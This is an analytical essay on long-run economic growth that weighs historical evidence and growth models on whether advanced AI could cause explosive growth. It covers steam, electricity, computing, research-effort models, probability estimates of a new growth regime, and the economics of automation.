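Steam added almost nothing to growth during the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution. In 1830, six decades after Watt's patent, British industry still got as much power from water as from steam. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill just over £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910, as engineers learned to build safe high-pressure boilers and physicists worked out the theory of heat. The best engines of the early 20th century needed about a fifteenth as much coal as Newcomen's to do the same work.

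Crafts estimates that steam had its main effect on growth about 80 years after Watt's patent. For electricity, the delay was about 40 years from the first commercial power stations. Early electric factories often kept the layout of steam-powered ones. In the 1920s, manufacturers gave each machine its own motor, which let them use lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order of the work. This reorganization accounts for well over half of electricity's contribution in that decade.

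Computing took less time to affect growth. The microchip was invented in 1959, and between 1974 and 1995 computing was already adding twice as much to growth as electricity had at its peak. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts thinks the real paradox is that economists expected so much so soon.

These estimates are uncertain, especially for electricity. An earlier comparison, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001), put electricity's contribution in the 1920s at 0.98 points, more than twice the later figure. Statisticians also adjust more fully for quality improvements in computers than in steam engines, which Crafts thinks raises computing's estimated contribution by a little under 0.2 points. Growth accounting does not show how much slower growth would have been without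 a technology, because investors would have put their money into something else.

None of these corrections changes the scale of technology's contribution to growth. To raise American growth from 2% to 20%, a technology would have to add 18 percentage points a year, twelve times what computing added in its best decade. Early forecasts of AI's contribution were in the same range as electricity's or lower. *AI and Productivity* (Haskel, Bontadini and colleagues, 2025) cites one estimate that AI will add 0.064 points a year to productivity growth and another of 0.14 to 0.38 points.

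Computing contributed a lot to growth, but overall growth rose little because the rest of the economy was slowing down. Between 1974 and 2012, the industries that produce computing equipment and software accounted for about 54% of growth in American total factor productivity. Crafts and Woltjer conclude that a sequence of dominant technologies cannot explain long-run productivity growth; many smaller improvements mattered at least as much.

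Major technologies such as electricity and computers seem to have helped sustain the growth rate as other sources of growth weakened, without multiplying it. This supports the argument that growth since 1870 has been a single regime. It gives less support for the years before 1870, since steam can explain very little of the change in growth around 1800.

### The slowdown since the 1970s

American productivity growth rose and fell more than growth in income per person. Total factor productivity grew by 0.9% a year in 1899–1909, 1.9% in 1929–1941 and 2.2% in 1960–1973. Its growth then slowed to 0.5% in 1973–1989 and recovered only to 1.0% in the 1990s. Income growth was steadier partly because more women took paid work.

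Robert Gordon has made the best-known case that this slowdown is lasting. He attributes the fast growth of the mid-20th century to a few groups of inventions, including electricity, the internal combustion engine, new chemicals and modern communications. People can gain only once from changes such as replacing the horse with the car.

The figures support Gordon on the timing but only partly on the cause. According to estimates Crafts and Woltjer cite, the industries behind his great inventions produced only 38% of productivity growth between 1899 and 1941. Productivity also grew remarkably fast during the Great Depression, and economic historians do not fully understand why.

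In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Magnus Vinding extends the argument to the future, noting that economists' long-range forecasts mostly show growth declining. Moore's law is running out, and since about 2013 the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers has fallen increasingly far below its old trend. Many machines are also close to their physical limits. Electric motors already turn about 90% of their energy into motion, so no future motor can be more than about 11% more efficient.

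This is good evidence that particular technologies level off, but weaker evidence about the whole economy, which has kept growing for two centuries while one technology after another matured. Technologies can also improve in ways other than efficiency. Solar power has spread mainly because panels became cheap, and the best panels still capture less than half of the energy in sunlight. Vinding also supported his argument with the claim that the computing power behind the largest AI training runs had apparently stopped growing after 2018, but it has grown enormously since.

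### Fewer new researchers

Jones's model gives the pessimists a more general argument, because research effort is growing more slowly than it did. The number of researchers in the United States grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. In the model, long-run growth would fall by about a third if the slower rates lasted.

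The slowdown almost disappears when Jones adds China and Russia to the OECD, with the number of researchers growing 3.2% a year before 2003 and 3.0% after. It is unclear how much weight to give the Chinese figures, because some of those researchers were helping China catch up rather than advancing the frontier. China's share of frontier research has probably risen since Jones's data end, which makes the slowdown in the rich countries less worrying than it looks on its own.

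Population is the deeper problem, because rich countries as a group had only 1.7 births per woman in 2015–2020, and a population needs slightly more than two to replace itself. Jones shows that if the number of researchers starts to shrink permanently, progress slows toward a limit, because each generation of researchers is smaller and faces harder problems.

With λ = 1, the limit is

final A / present A = (1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

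where g is the present growth rate of technology and η is the rate at which the number of researchers falls. If β is 3 and both rates are 1% a year, the result is 4^(1/3), or 1.59. Technology would end up 59% better than today and then stop improving. At the present 1% a year, it would get there in less than 50 years.

The world can delay the expected slowdown for a long time by bringing more people into research and invention. Only one or two people in a thousand do research. Jones estimates that the number of researchers could rise between threefold and sevenfold as China, India and other countries develop, which might add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for a century. Women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016, and removing the barriers they face could add as much as 0.3 points. These gains are large enough to offset much of the slowdown, but too small to produce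 a new regime.

The case for doubting a coming transition is therefore strong. Three of the most important technologies in history did not multiply the growth rate, and the inputs that kept growth going are becoming scarcer. On this evidence, growth is more likely to fall than rise over the coming decades.

### If researchers could be manufactured

The sceptic's case depends on researchers being people, but AI is the obvious candidate for a machine that could replace them. If factories could make such machines, extra output could again pay for more research, restoring Kremer's feedback loop without any change in birth rates. In Jones's model, growth accelerates without limit if machines replace people in every task, in both research and production.

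Crafts, who did much to show how little steam and electricity added to growth at first, takes this possibility seriously in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021). Like Mokyr, he sees the Industrial Revolution mainly as the invention of a new way to invent. He thinks AI could do something similar by making research more productive.

History gives only limited guidance on whether automating research raises growth, because steam engines and electric motors did not do research. But computers, lasers and DNA sequencing machines have taken over parts of research, and American growth has not risen. Jones regards this as a real problem for the theory, but notes that growth might have fallen without these machines.

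How much work machines would have to take over for growth to become explosive depends on β. In Jones's model, if people still produce all the goods but machines do a share m of research, and the economy buys more machines as its output grows, long-run growth is n/(β − m), where n is population growth. If β is two-thirds, growth becomes explosive once machines do two-thirds of research. If β is 3, as the figures for the whole American economy suggest, even complete automation of research only raises long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, because ideas get harder to find faster than rising output can pay for more machines. Explosive growth would then require machines to take over much of the work of producing goods as well.

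## From past regimes to the odds of a new one

Jones's model describes what would make growth explode, but gives no probability that it will happen. The single-regime argument instead bases the odds of a new regime in the next few decades on how rare past transitions have been. Calculating those odds requires deciding when the present regime began, how to measure its age, and whether age makes a regime more or less likely to end.

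### Counting in calendar years

The simplest estimate uses only the age of the present regime. Suppose we are equally likely to be living at any point in its lifetime, and let r be the fraction of that lifetime that has already passed. If the regime is t years old, it will last t/r years in total. It ends within the next x years if t/r is less than t + x, which means that r is above t/(t + x). Since r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of this is

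x / (x + t)

A regime that has lasted 300 years therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 300 and a 9% chance (30/330) of ending within the next 30.

| Start of the present regime | Age in 2026 (years) | Chance of ending within 30 years | Chance of ending by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 (first break in English productivity) | 426 | 7% | 15% |
| 1726 (grouped) | 300 | 9% | 20% |
| 1820 | 206 | 13% | 26% |
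| 1870 | 156 | 16% | 32% |
| 1903 (split) | 123 | 20% | 38% |
| 1933 (break in American productivity) | 93 | 24% | 44% |

Grouping cuts the 30-year chance of a many-fold jump in world growth from 20% to 9%. Even a 9% chance of such a jump is not negligible.

This rule ignores the earlier regimes. Including them while still counting in years gives an absurdly low chance of a transition in the next 30 years, about 0.003%, based on two transitions in two million years. Almost all of those years belong to a hunting economy that took 230,000 years to double. Even the simple rule would have done badly in 1700, when the farming regime was about 6,400 years old, because it would have put the chance of a transition within 30 years at 0.5%. One unlikely event doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but it is a reason to look for a better unit than the year.

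### Counting in doublings of output

The main alternative is to measure a regime's age by how many times output has doubled. One possible reason, from Hanson, is that a new way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. If so, a century of fast growth brings a transition much closer than a century of stagnation does.

In Hanson's four-term fit, output doubled 8.7 times under hunting, 7.5 times under farming, 3.2 times under the unnamed 58-year term, and 6.3 times under industry by 2000. World output has since grown about 2.3-fold, or another 1.2 doublings. According to Roodman, it had already doubled by 2019. If all modern growth counts as one regime, that regime has lasted 3.2 + 6.3 + 1.2 = 10.7 doublings so far, out of 26.9 in the whole record.

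The traditional way to estimate the chance of a rare event is Laplace's rule. If the event happened in S out of T trials, the rule puts its chance in the next trial at (S + 1)/(T + 2). But the answer depends on what counts as a trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. The chance of another quiet decade is 67% if a decade counts as one trial, but 52% if each year does.

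They avoid the problem by assuming that events occur at a constant but unknown rate, λ. Before looking at the data, they weight each possible rate by 1/λ, the only weighting that gives the same answer whatever unit is used.

1. If transitions occur at a rate of λ per doubling, the likelihood that a regime ends after exactly d doublings is λe^(−λd). For hunting and farming this gives λe^(−8.7λ) and λe^(−7.5λ).
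2. The present regime has not ended, so it contributes only the chance of surviving 10.7 doublings, e^(−10.7λ).
3. Multiplying all three gives λ²e^(−26.9λ), and the initial weighting of 1/λ turns this into λe^(−26.9λ).
4. At the 2025 growth rate, output doubles in 20 years, so the next 30 years contain 1.5 doublings. The chance of no transition in that time is e^(−1.5λ). Its average over all possible rates, weighted as in step 3, is (26.9/28.4)² = 0.897.

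The chance of a transition within 30 years is therefore about 10%. Splitting the present regime after its first 3.2 doublings leaves the total at 26.9 doublings but adds a third transition, so the exponent rises from 2 to 3 and the chance rises to 15%.

In general, with S transitions in T doublings, the chance of another within the next t doublings is

1 − (T / (T + t))^S

With a single transition, this reduces to the rule for calendar years.

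### How firm these figures are

The table shows how the 30-year chance changes with other reasonable choices.

| Calculation | Grouped | Split |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 10% | 15% |
| With one imaginary extra transition | 15% | 20% |
| With official output figures since 1700 | 11% | 17% |
| With future growth of 2.5% a year | 7% | 11% |
| Without the hunting era | 8% | 15% |

Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding the imaginary transition so that the formula still works for events that have never happened, but they warn that it exaggerates the chance of events we have good reason to think are rare. Adding it raises the grouped estimate as much as splitting the regime does, so the dispute over grouping matters no more here than a technical choice about the starting assumption.

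Using official figures makes little difference. Without De Long's allowance for new kinds of goods, world output has doubled about 7.8 times since 1700, which lowers the total number of doublings only from 27 to 24. Slower future growth matters more, because fewer doublings then fit into 30 years. The 2.5% growth rate comes from Roodman, who calls that rate or less a reasonable expectation for this century if population growth slows and poorer countries run out of technology to copy.

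The rate itself is a larger source of uncertainty, because two transitions are too few to estimate it precisely. The middle 90% of plausible rates give a 30-year chance of 2% to 23% for the grouped regime and 4% to 30% for the split regime. These ranges overlap so much that the gap between 10% and 15% looks minor.

Katja Grace (2014), in notes for an online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, points out that any explanation of the two transitions also has to fit the many times when no transition happened. The calculation includes this evidence through its count of 26.9 doublings, but it can't show what caused the transitions. Grace knew of no good explanation of what made those two periods special.

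### Why a long-lived regime may be due to end

Under both rules, each year or doubling that passes without a transition makes a transition in the next one look less likely. That is sensible when we have no idea how long something will last, but it can be badly wrong when we do. For example, the rule for calendar years gives a 90-year-old a 25% chance of dying within 30 years, because it doesn't use what we know about human lifespans.

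If growth regimes also typically last a similar number of doublings, treating growth since 1700 as one regime makes a new one soon more likely rather than less. That single regime has lasted 10.7 doublings, more than either hunting or farming. Hanson concludes in the blog post *Flexible Law Wins* that "we are already overdue for another transition" and that one will probably come within a century or so.

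If the regime is split, the industrial period since 1903 has lasted about 7.5 doublings, the same as farming and 1.2 fewer than hunting. At the present pace, it would reach hunting's total around 2050. So if regimes last a similar number of doublings, treating growth since 1700 as one regime brings the expected transition closer than splitting it does, but under the other two rules it makes a transition less likely.

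Grouping appeals partly because it makes past regimes look alike. Hunting and farming lasted for similar numbers of doublings. If regimes ended at random, with a constant chance per doubling, two lifespans would be this close only about 7% of the time. Anyone who takes the similarity as a sign of a real pattern should also expect the present regime to end soon.

Still, "overdue" is too strong. On official figures, the grouped regime has lasted 7.8 doublings, barely more than farming and less than hunting. Most of the apparent excess comes from De Long's rough allowance for new goods. The supposed typical lifespan is also based on only two completed regimes, and nobody can measure the starting population of one of them well.

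### Hanson's dates and speeds

Hanson's 2000 paper makes forecasts by assuming that growth regimes are similar. It treats the length of each earlier regime as a sample of how long the present one might last, and each earlier speed-up as a sample of the next. The earlier regimes include the growth of animal brains, which went through about 16 doublings before the human economy began.

| | Grouped (three modes) | Split (four terms) |
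|---|---|---|
| Next transition, if the present mode lasts as long as an earlier economic one | 1976 or 1996 | 1963, 2032 or 2066 |
| Next transition, if it lasts as long as brain growth | 2072 | 2162 |
| Next doubling time | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years |

Both dates in the first row for the grouped fit had already passed when Hanson published them. He also tried counting only the doublings after a mode becomes dominant. In the grouped fit, industry overtakes the older mode in 2020 and doubles every 6.3 years, so the forecast moves to 2067 or 2075, or to 2120 with brain growth as the guide. Starting the count later thus delays the predicted transition by 80 or 90 years.

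The forecast speeds come from dividing the present doubling time by the size of past speed-ups. In the split fit, the present doubling time is 15 years. Halving it 1.9 times, as in the change around 1903, gives 4 years, while halving it 8.1 times, as in the change to farming, gives about 20 days. In the grouped fit, the present doubling time is 6.3 years and the past speed-ups all involve between 7.2 and 7.9 halvings, so every forecast is between one and two and a half weeks.

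This grouping implies a larger next transition. Growth is usually called explosive once it reaches 30% a year, a rate at which output doubles every 2.6 years. A repeat of the change around 1903 would bring growth of only 19% a year. But if only the changes to farming and industry count as transitions, the typical transition speeds growth up more than a hundredfold, and another one would take it far past 30%.

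In Hanson's example of how fast this would be, a transition first noticeably affects growth in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. In *Flexible Law Wins*, he similarly expects the change to take about five years, because earlier transitions took less than a quarter of the previous regime's doubling time. His own grouped fit appears to contradict this, since a quarter of farming's doubling time is about 230 years, but the fitted transition to industry takes more than four centuries.

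Hanson considers the forecasts of speed more reliable than those of timing, because refitting the model to data up to 1900 changed the estimated date of industry's arrival much more than its estimated doubling time. But the grouped forecasts start from the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years. If they started from the actual 20 years, the same speed-ups would give a new doubling time of four to seven weeks.

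His confidence also varied. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) said a transition might come within about 50 years, with a new doubling time between one month and four years. In the May 2000 version of the paper, he called a dramatic change within a century likely and said that conclusion was hard to escape. By December, he had softened this, writing that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear in that time.

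The weaker wording suits the evidence better. In the Cold Takes post on economic history, Karnofsky acknowledges that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern in timing or speed, but still regards Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess. The extrapolation reasonably describes what would happen if the pattern continued, but three or four samples are too few to show whether it will.

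### Davidson's odds for human-level AI

Another approach starts from how long researchers usually take to achieve an ambitious technological goal, rather than from growth regimes. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The aim was to estimate a prior, which is a starting probability chosen before looking at how AI research is going.

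Davidson began with Laplace's rule, counting each year since AI's founding conference in 1956 as a failed trial. After 64 failures by 2020, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or 65/81, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year, so Davidson used a first-year chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 instead, based on how often comparable projects succeed. The comparisons included ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and technologies that transform work and society.

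If the first-year chance is 1 in 300, the chance after n failed years is 1/(300 + n), and the estimate for 2036 drops from 20% to 4%. If there is still no AGI at the end of 2026, the same calculation gives about a 7.5% chance of AGI over the following 30 years.

Davidson then replaced calendar years with measures of research effort. One version counts percentage increases in the total years researchers have worked on AI, and another counts increases in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 contained many more trials.

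| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researchers' working time | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The central estimate gives each of these three measures an initial weight of 30% and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

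Counting growth regimes in doublings gives similar odds. If output keeps doubling every 20 years, the chance of a transition by 2100 is 23% with grouping and 32% without. The two methods estimate different events, because AGI might raise growth too little to start a new regime, and a new regime might have some other cause. Still, a cautious method built on quite different comparisons also gives a new technology of this importance a substantial chance this century.

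Davidson's analysis also shows that 64 years of failure to build AGI do not, on their own, push the estimate for 2036 much below 5%. A much lower estimate requires a belief, held before any research began, that the task would take hundreds or thousands of years. Similarly, three centuries without a new growth regime can't make one very unlikely in the next few decades unless there is some other reason to think that regimes last for millennia.

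### The choice of clock

The choice of what to count changes the answer almost fourfold in Davidson's central case, and it can matter even more for growth regimes. Hanson mentions a model in which the number of chances to discover a new growth mode is proportional to the size of the economy. Each unit of output then brings the same chance of a transition, so the natural measure of a regime's age is the world's total output during it.

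On Maddison's and the World Bank's figures, total output since 1700 is about 32 times the output of 2025. If output doubles every 20 years, the next 30 years will add about 53 times the output of 2025. The chance of a transition in that time is then 53/(53 + 32), or 62%. If the regime began in 1903 instead of 1700, the chance is 64%. The choice of start date makes little difference on this measure because nearly all output since 1700 came after 1903.

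This figure is probably much too high. It rests on the assumption that a given amount of output is as likely to lead to a breakthrough now as in 1700, but the American evidence suggests that ideas have become much harder to find. Counting in doublings allows for this, because each doubling takes about twice as much output as the last but brings the same chance of a transition. It is therefore a sensible compromise between counting years and counting total output, though nobody has shown that the difficulty of starting a new regime rises at exactly this rate.

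Another approach is to count people. A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests treating ourselves as a random pick from everyone who has ever wondered when AGI will arrive. If the number of such people grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them live during the last doubling, so we should expect AGI soon. This conclusion follows from whom we choose to count and uses no information about the technology.

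The estimates also assume that the chosen model is right. In Roodman's hyperbolic model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. No one can justify such near-certainty with a model that has overpredicted growth since 1990. The 10% and 15% estimates from regime counts are less extreme, but they also leave out the chance that history is not a series of transitions occurring at a constant rate.

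### How much evidence it takes to change the odds

Direct evidence about a technology can change any of these starting figures. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a transition is coming divided by its probability if one is not. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, so evidence that is nine times as probable if a transition is coming raises the chance to 50%.

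| Starting estimate for the next 30 years | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, grouped (9%) | 10 | 90 |
| Doublings, grouped (10%) | 8.7 | 79 |
| Doublings, split (15%) | 5.7 | 51 |
| Calendar years, split (20%) | 4.1 | 37 |

Evidence with a ratio of nine is fairly strong but not extraordinary. A medical test has that ratio if it detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy people. If we measure in doublings, the choice of grouping changes the odds by a factor of only about 1.5. These numbers support Karnofsky's view that forecasts of transformative AI don't face a very high burden of proof just because they would break with steady growth. Given the history of growth, it is reasonable to ask for good evidence before expecting a transition, as long as we take such evidence into account when it appears.

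The 10% starting figure already reflects some of the evidence that people cite against a transition. Electricity and computers did not multiply the growth rate, and the calculation counts the doublings that took place while they spread. Lowering the 10% because of their record would count the same evidence twice, though that record can still help in judging what a new technology is likely to do.

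A likelihood ratio also depends on how often similar evidence is a false alarm. Electricity and computers spread through the economy without starting a transition, so evidence that AI is spreading the same way would raise the odds only a little. Evidence that AI can replace human researchers and workers would raise them much more, because no earlier technology did that across the whole economy. Growth models also give specific reasons to expect growth to accelerate if one does.

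## How advanced AI could change what limits growth

An economy can use part of its output to build more factories, power stations and computers, but it can't build more workers. Most growth models therefore treat labour as the input that limits growth in the long run. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use this point to answer sceptics who note that electricity, cars and computers never multiplied the growth rate. Those inventions made workers more productive, but the economy still needed the workers. If AI could do most jobs, companies could buy labour as equipment, and the workforce could grow as fast as the stock of machines.

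### Labour compared with land

AI might do for labour what coal did for land in England, where growth sped up once production depended less on farmland.

Labour is at least as important to production now as land was before industry. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put labour's average share of American business income since 1950 at 65%. In pre-industrial England, 1% more land raised output by a little over half a percent. Replacing labour could also have a stronger effect than replacing land did, because a machine that can do any job can help to build the next machine. Steam engines helped to drain coal mines, but miners still had to dig the coal.

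On the other hand, land had only a few main uses, such as growing food, fodder, fibre and fuel, and coal replaced it only for fuel. Labour has thousands of uses, and a machine that replaces people in some of them leaves labour for the rest as scarce as before.

England's experience also suggests that removing one limit exposes another. Once land mattered less, the supply of people and ideas limited growth. The growth rate has risen about 30-fold since the farming era, and one new limit, slow population growth, appeared along the way. From this, Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimate a 40% chance that another limit will appear before growth rises tenfold, using the same rule for rare events that gave the odds of a new regime. They put the chance that a new limit prevents explosive growth well below 40%, partly because explosive growth could withstand stronger diminishing returns than present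 economies show, and partly because a rapid build-up of digital workers could still make growth explosive for some time.

### Machines that do all the work

If machines did all the work, growth would depend on how fast the economy could build more of them:

growth rate = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose people save and invest 25% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. If a unit of capital yields a third of a unit of output a year, growth is 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or about 3%. If it yields two units, growth is 0.25 × 2 − 0.05, or 45%, and output doubles in less than two years.

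The same equation describes capital in today's economy, except that the yield falls when capital outgrows the workforce. If people doubled their saving to 50%, growth would jump to about 12%. Companies would then have more machines than their workers could use well, and growth would return to about 3% once the yield had fallen to a sixth. In a fully automated economy, new capital includes its own workers, so the yield doesn't fall and growth stays at 12%.

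Full automation therefore changes what limits growth but does not necessarily make growth faster. If capital yielded no more than it does now, an automated economy would still grow by 3%. Explosive growth requires both full automation and a much higher yield on capital.

*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) reached a similar conclusion from a simple model of saving and investment. Investors fund the best projects first, so a technology speeds up growth substantially only if it raises the return on the worst project that still gets funded, which requires improving almost every kind of capital. Even free electricity generation would have only a small effect at first, Hanson argued, because most of the price of electricity pays for delivery. No technology had met this condition by 1998. Machines that could do any job would come closer than any earlier technology, since making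 and running almost every kind of capital takes labour.

The yield on capital depends largely on what a digital worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that AI could match a person using as much computation as the brain, which they put at 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 2023 prices, that comes to about $15,000 per worker. They also assumed that 1% more workers raise output by 0.7% and 1% more of all other capital raises it by 0.3%. Under these assumptions, each unit of capital yields 1.5 units of output a year, so an economy that saves about 20% of its output grows by 30% a year, even if technology never improves.

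This calculation probably overstates how easily growth could become explosive. To grow that fast, the economy puts 70% of its investment into digital workers, leaving each with only about $6,400 of other capital, compared with about $424,000 per American worker on the same paper's figures. The formula implies that workers with 1/66 as much capital would still produce more than a quarter as much, which is hard to believe for a factory or a railway.

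Digital workers would also need robot bodies to do physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a cost of about $100,000 for an industrial robot system. If every digital worker needed one, their formula would require the economy to save more than 80% of its output. They also acknowledge that if the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. But computation is getting cheaper, and they expected its cost to halve about every two and a half years, so it would cost a sixteenth as much after a decade. Mass production could also make robots much cheaper.

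Automation may also change the saving rate, because it affects who earns income. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings fund part of today's investment, so automation that cuts wages too quickly can reduce the savings that fund it. This risk ends once the owners of machines save enough to fund all further automation, a point Edhan and Hellman call breakaway. Automation can help an economy sustain breakaway even while lowering its output, if it shifts enough income to those owners.

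### Research that machines can do

Better technology can also raise the yield of capital, and AI might speed up the research that produces it. This possibility was central to Davidson's 2021 growth report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. According to Davidson, falling birth rates broke the feedback loop between people and ideas, but AI systems that do research could restore it because extra output can pay for more of these systems.

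Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too. He was less convinced by forecasts of steady growth. In most models, growth stays constant only if some quantity has exactly the right value. The model he found most convincing produces steady growth only if the population grows at a constant rate, but the United Nations expects population growth to slow.

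The forecasts in the main expert survey he found conflicted with his view of explosive growth. Every respondent was at least 90% sure that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. But the survey gave them growth figures only for the 20th century, had no questions about explosive growth and didn't mention advanced AI.

Restoring the loop speeds up growth only if it outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the condition using two quantities:

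- r is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%.
- b is the percentage by which output rises when everything that the economy can build or buy more of, including digital workers, rises by 1% and technology stays the same.

If the economy expands both its research and its other inputs by 1%, output eventually rises by (b + r)%. When b + r is greater than 1, each round of investment allows a proportionally larger one, and growth keeps accelerating.

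The American evidence that ideas are getting harder to find implies an r of about 0.32, so b has to exceed 0.68. Capital's share of American business income, a rough measure of b today, was 42% in 2023. By this measure, machines would have to take over a little under half of the work people now do.

Growth can take more than a century to become explosive after an economy passes the threshold. Suppose machines do everything, so b is about 1, and research effort rises in step with output. An economy that accelerates steadily from 3% growth then takes about 120 years to reach 30%, because technology first has to make each unit of capital ten times as productive. Automated research can bring explosive growth within a few decades only if it starts with a large jump in research effort or if capital yields much more from the start.

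The value of r may also fall. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth*, a 2023 essay from the think tank FAI, predicts that r will drift towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough, because repeatedly doubling the number of AI researchers should bring smaller and smaller gains. This objection is reasonable, since nobody has observed research effort on that scale. But it applies only to research, and cheap digital workers could still speed up growth even if r were zero.

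A single value of r also leaves out spillovers between fields. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model these as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, their main result is that growth can run away despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough.

Links between fields can sustain growth that would die out in each field alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each 1% improvement in AI software leads to a further 0.6% improvement in software and 0.5% in computer chips, and that each 1% improvement in chips leads to a further 0.6% in chips and 0.5% in software. Without the links, a 1% gain in software leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and the total never exceeds 2.5%. With the links, a 1% gain in both fields leads to another 1.1% in both, then 1.21%,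 and so on without limit. Researchers who estimate these effects one field at a time can therefore miss a feedback loop that runs through several.

### Tasks that machines cannot do

Both routes to faster growth weaken if people still have to do some of the work. How much they weaken depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

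Suppose production consists of two equally important tasks, done in amounts x and y, with an elasticity of 0.5. Output is then

output = 2 / (1/x + 1/y)

If x and y are both 1, output is 1. Now suppose machines do the first task in unlimited amounts for free. The term 1/x disappears, and output only doubles to 2, even though half of all tasks are now free. If the workers who did the first task move to the second, y doubles and output reaches 4.

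Even these limited gains would raise growth dramatically if they came quickly. Doubling within ten years would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth, and quadrupling would add about 15. Neither reaches 30%, but the world economy has never grown by more than about 5% a year over a comparable period.

The gains are much larger if people keep only a small share of tasks. The table uses an elasticity of one third, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider pessimistic, and assumes that freed workers and equipment can move to other tasks.

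| Share of tasks that people still do | Total rise in output | Average yearly growth if it takes 10 years | Average yearly growth if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8-fold | 11% | 4% |
| 25% | 8-fold | 23% | 7% |
| 10% | 32-fold | 41% | 12% |
| 5% | 89-fold | 57% | 16% |

The speed of automation matters as much as the number of tasks automated. If automation takes 30 years, growth stays well below 30% a year even when machines come to do 95% of tasks.

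These figures assume that machines can do an unlimited amount of any task they take over. If AI could add only nine times the present input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. The larger figures would therefore require an enormous expansion of chip production.

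### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti expect weak links, the tasks that hold back the rest, to slow growth considerably. They use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. One piece of evidence for a low value is that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily have replaced other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on them.

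With this elasticity, automating an entire industry can add little to output. Software makes up about 2% of American output, and unlimited free software would raise output by only about 1%. Jones and Tonetti take cognitive work to be a third of the economy and estimate that an unlimited free supply of it would raise output by 18%. That estimate excludes the gain from moving the freed workers and equipment to the remaining tasks, which would bring the total increase to nearly 80%.

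The elasticity also limits growth in a fully automated economy. If labour became free and unlimited while other capital and technology stayed as they are, each unit of that capital would yield more, but only up to a point. Labour's 65% share of income and the earlier saving and depreciation rates give these upper limits:

| Elasticity between labour and other capital | Rise in output per unit of capital | Highest yearly growth |
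|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6-fold | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2.9-fold | 19% |
| 0.7 | 12-fold | 91% |

Much of the disagreement about explosive growth is therefore about this number. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates between 0.3 and 0.7 for capital and labour. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87, and implicitly use 1 in their calculation for digital workers. All the estimates come from economies in which machines could do only some jobs, so they may be a poor guide to one in which machines can do nearly all of them.

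Jones and Tonetti argue that past growth came mostly from moving work from people, who improved slowly, to machines, which improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened.

They then simulate two futures. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060, though only if machines eventually take over every task.

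Neither simulation is a firm forecast. The fast one starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the usual American rate. The slow one relies on estimates of past automation that Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. If automation was actually half as fast, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

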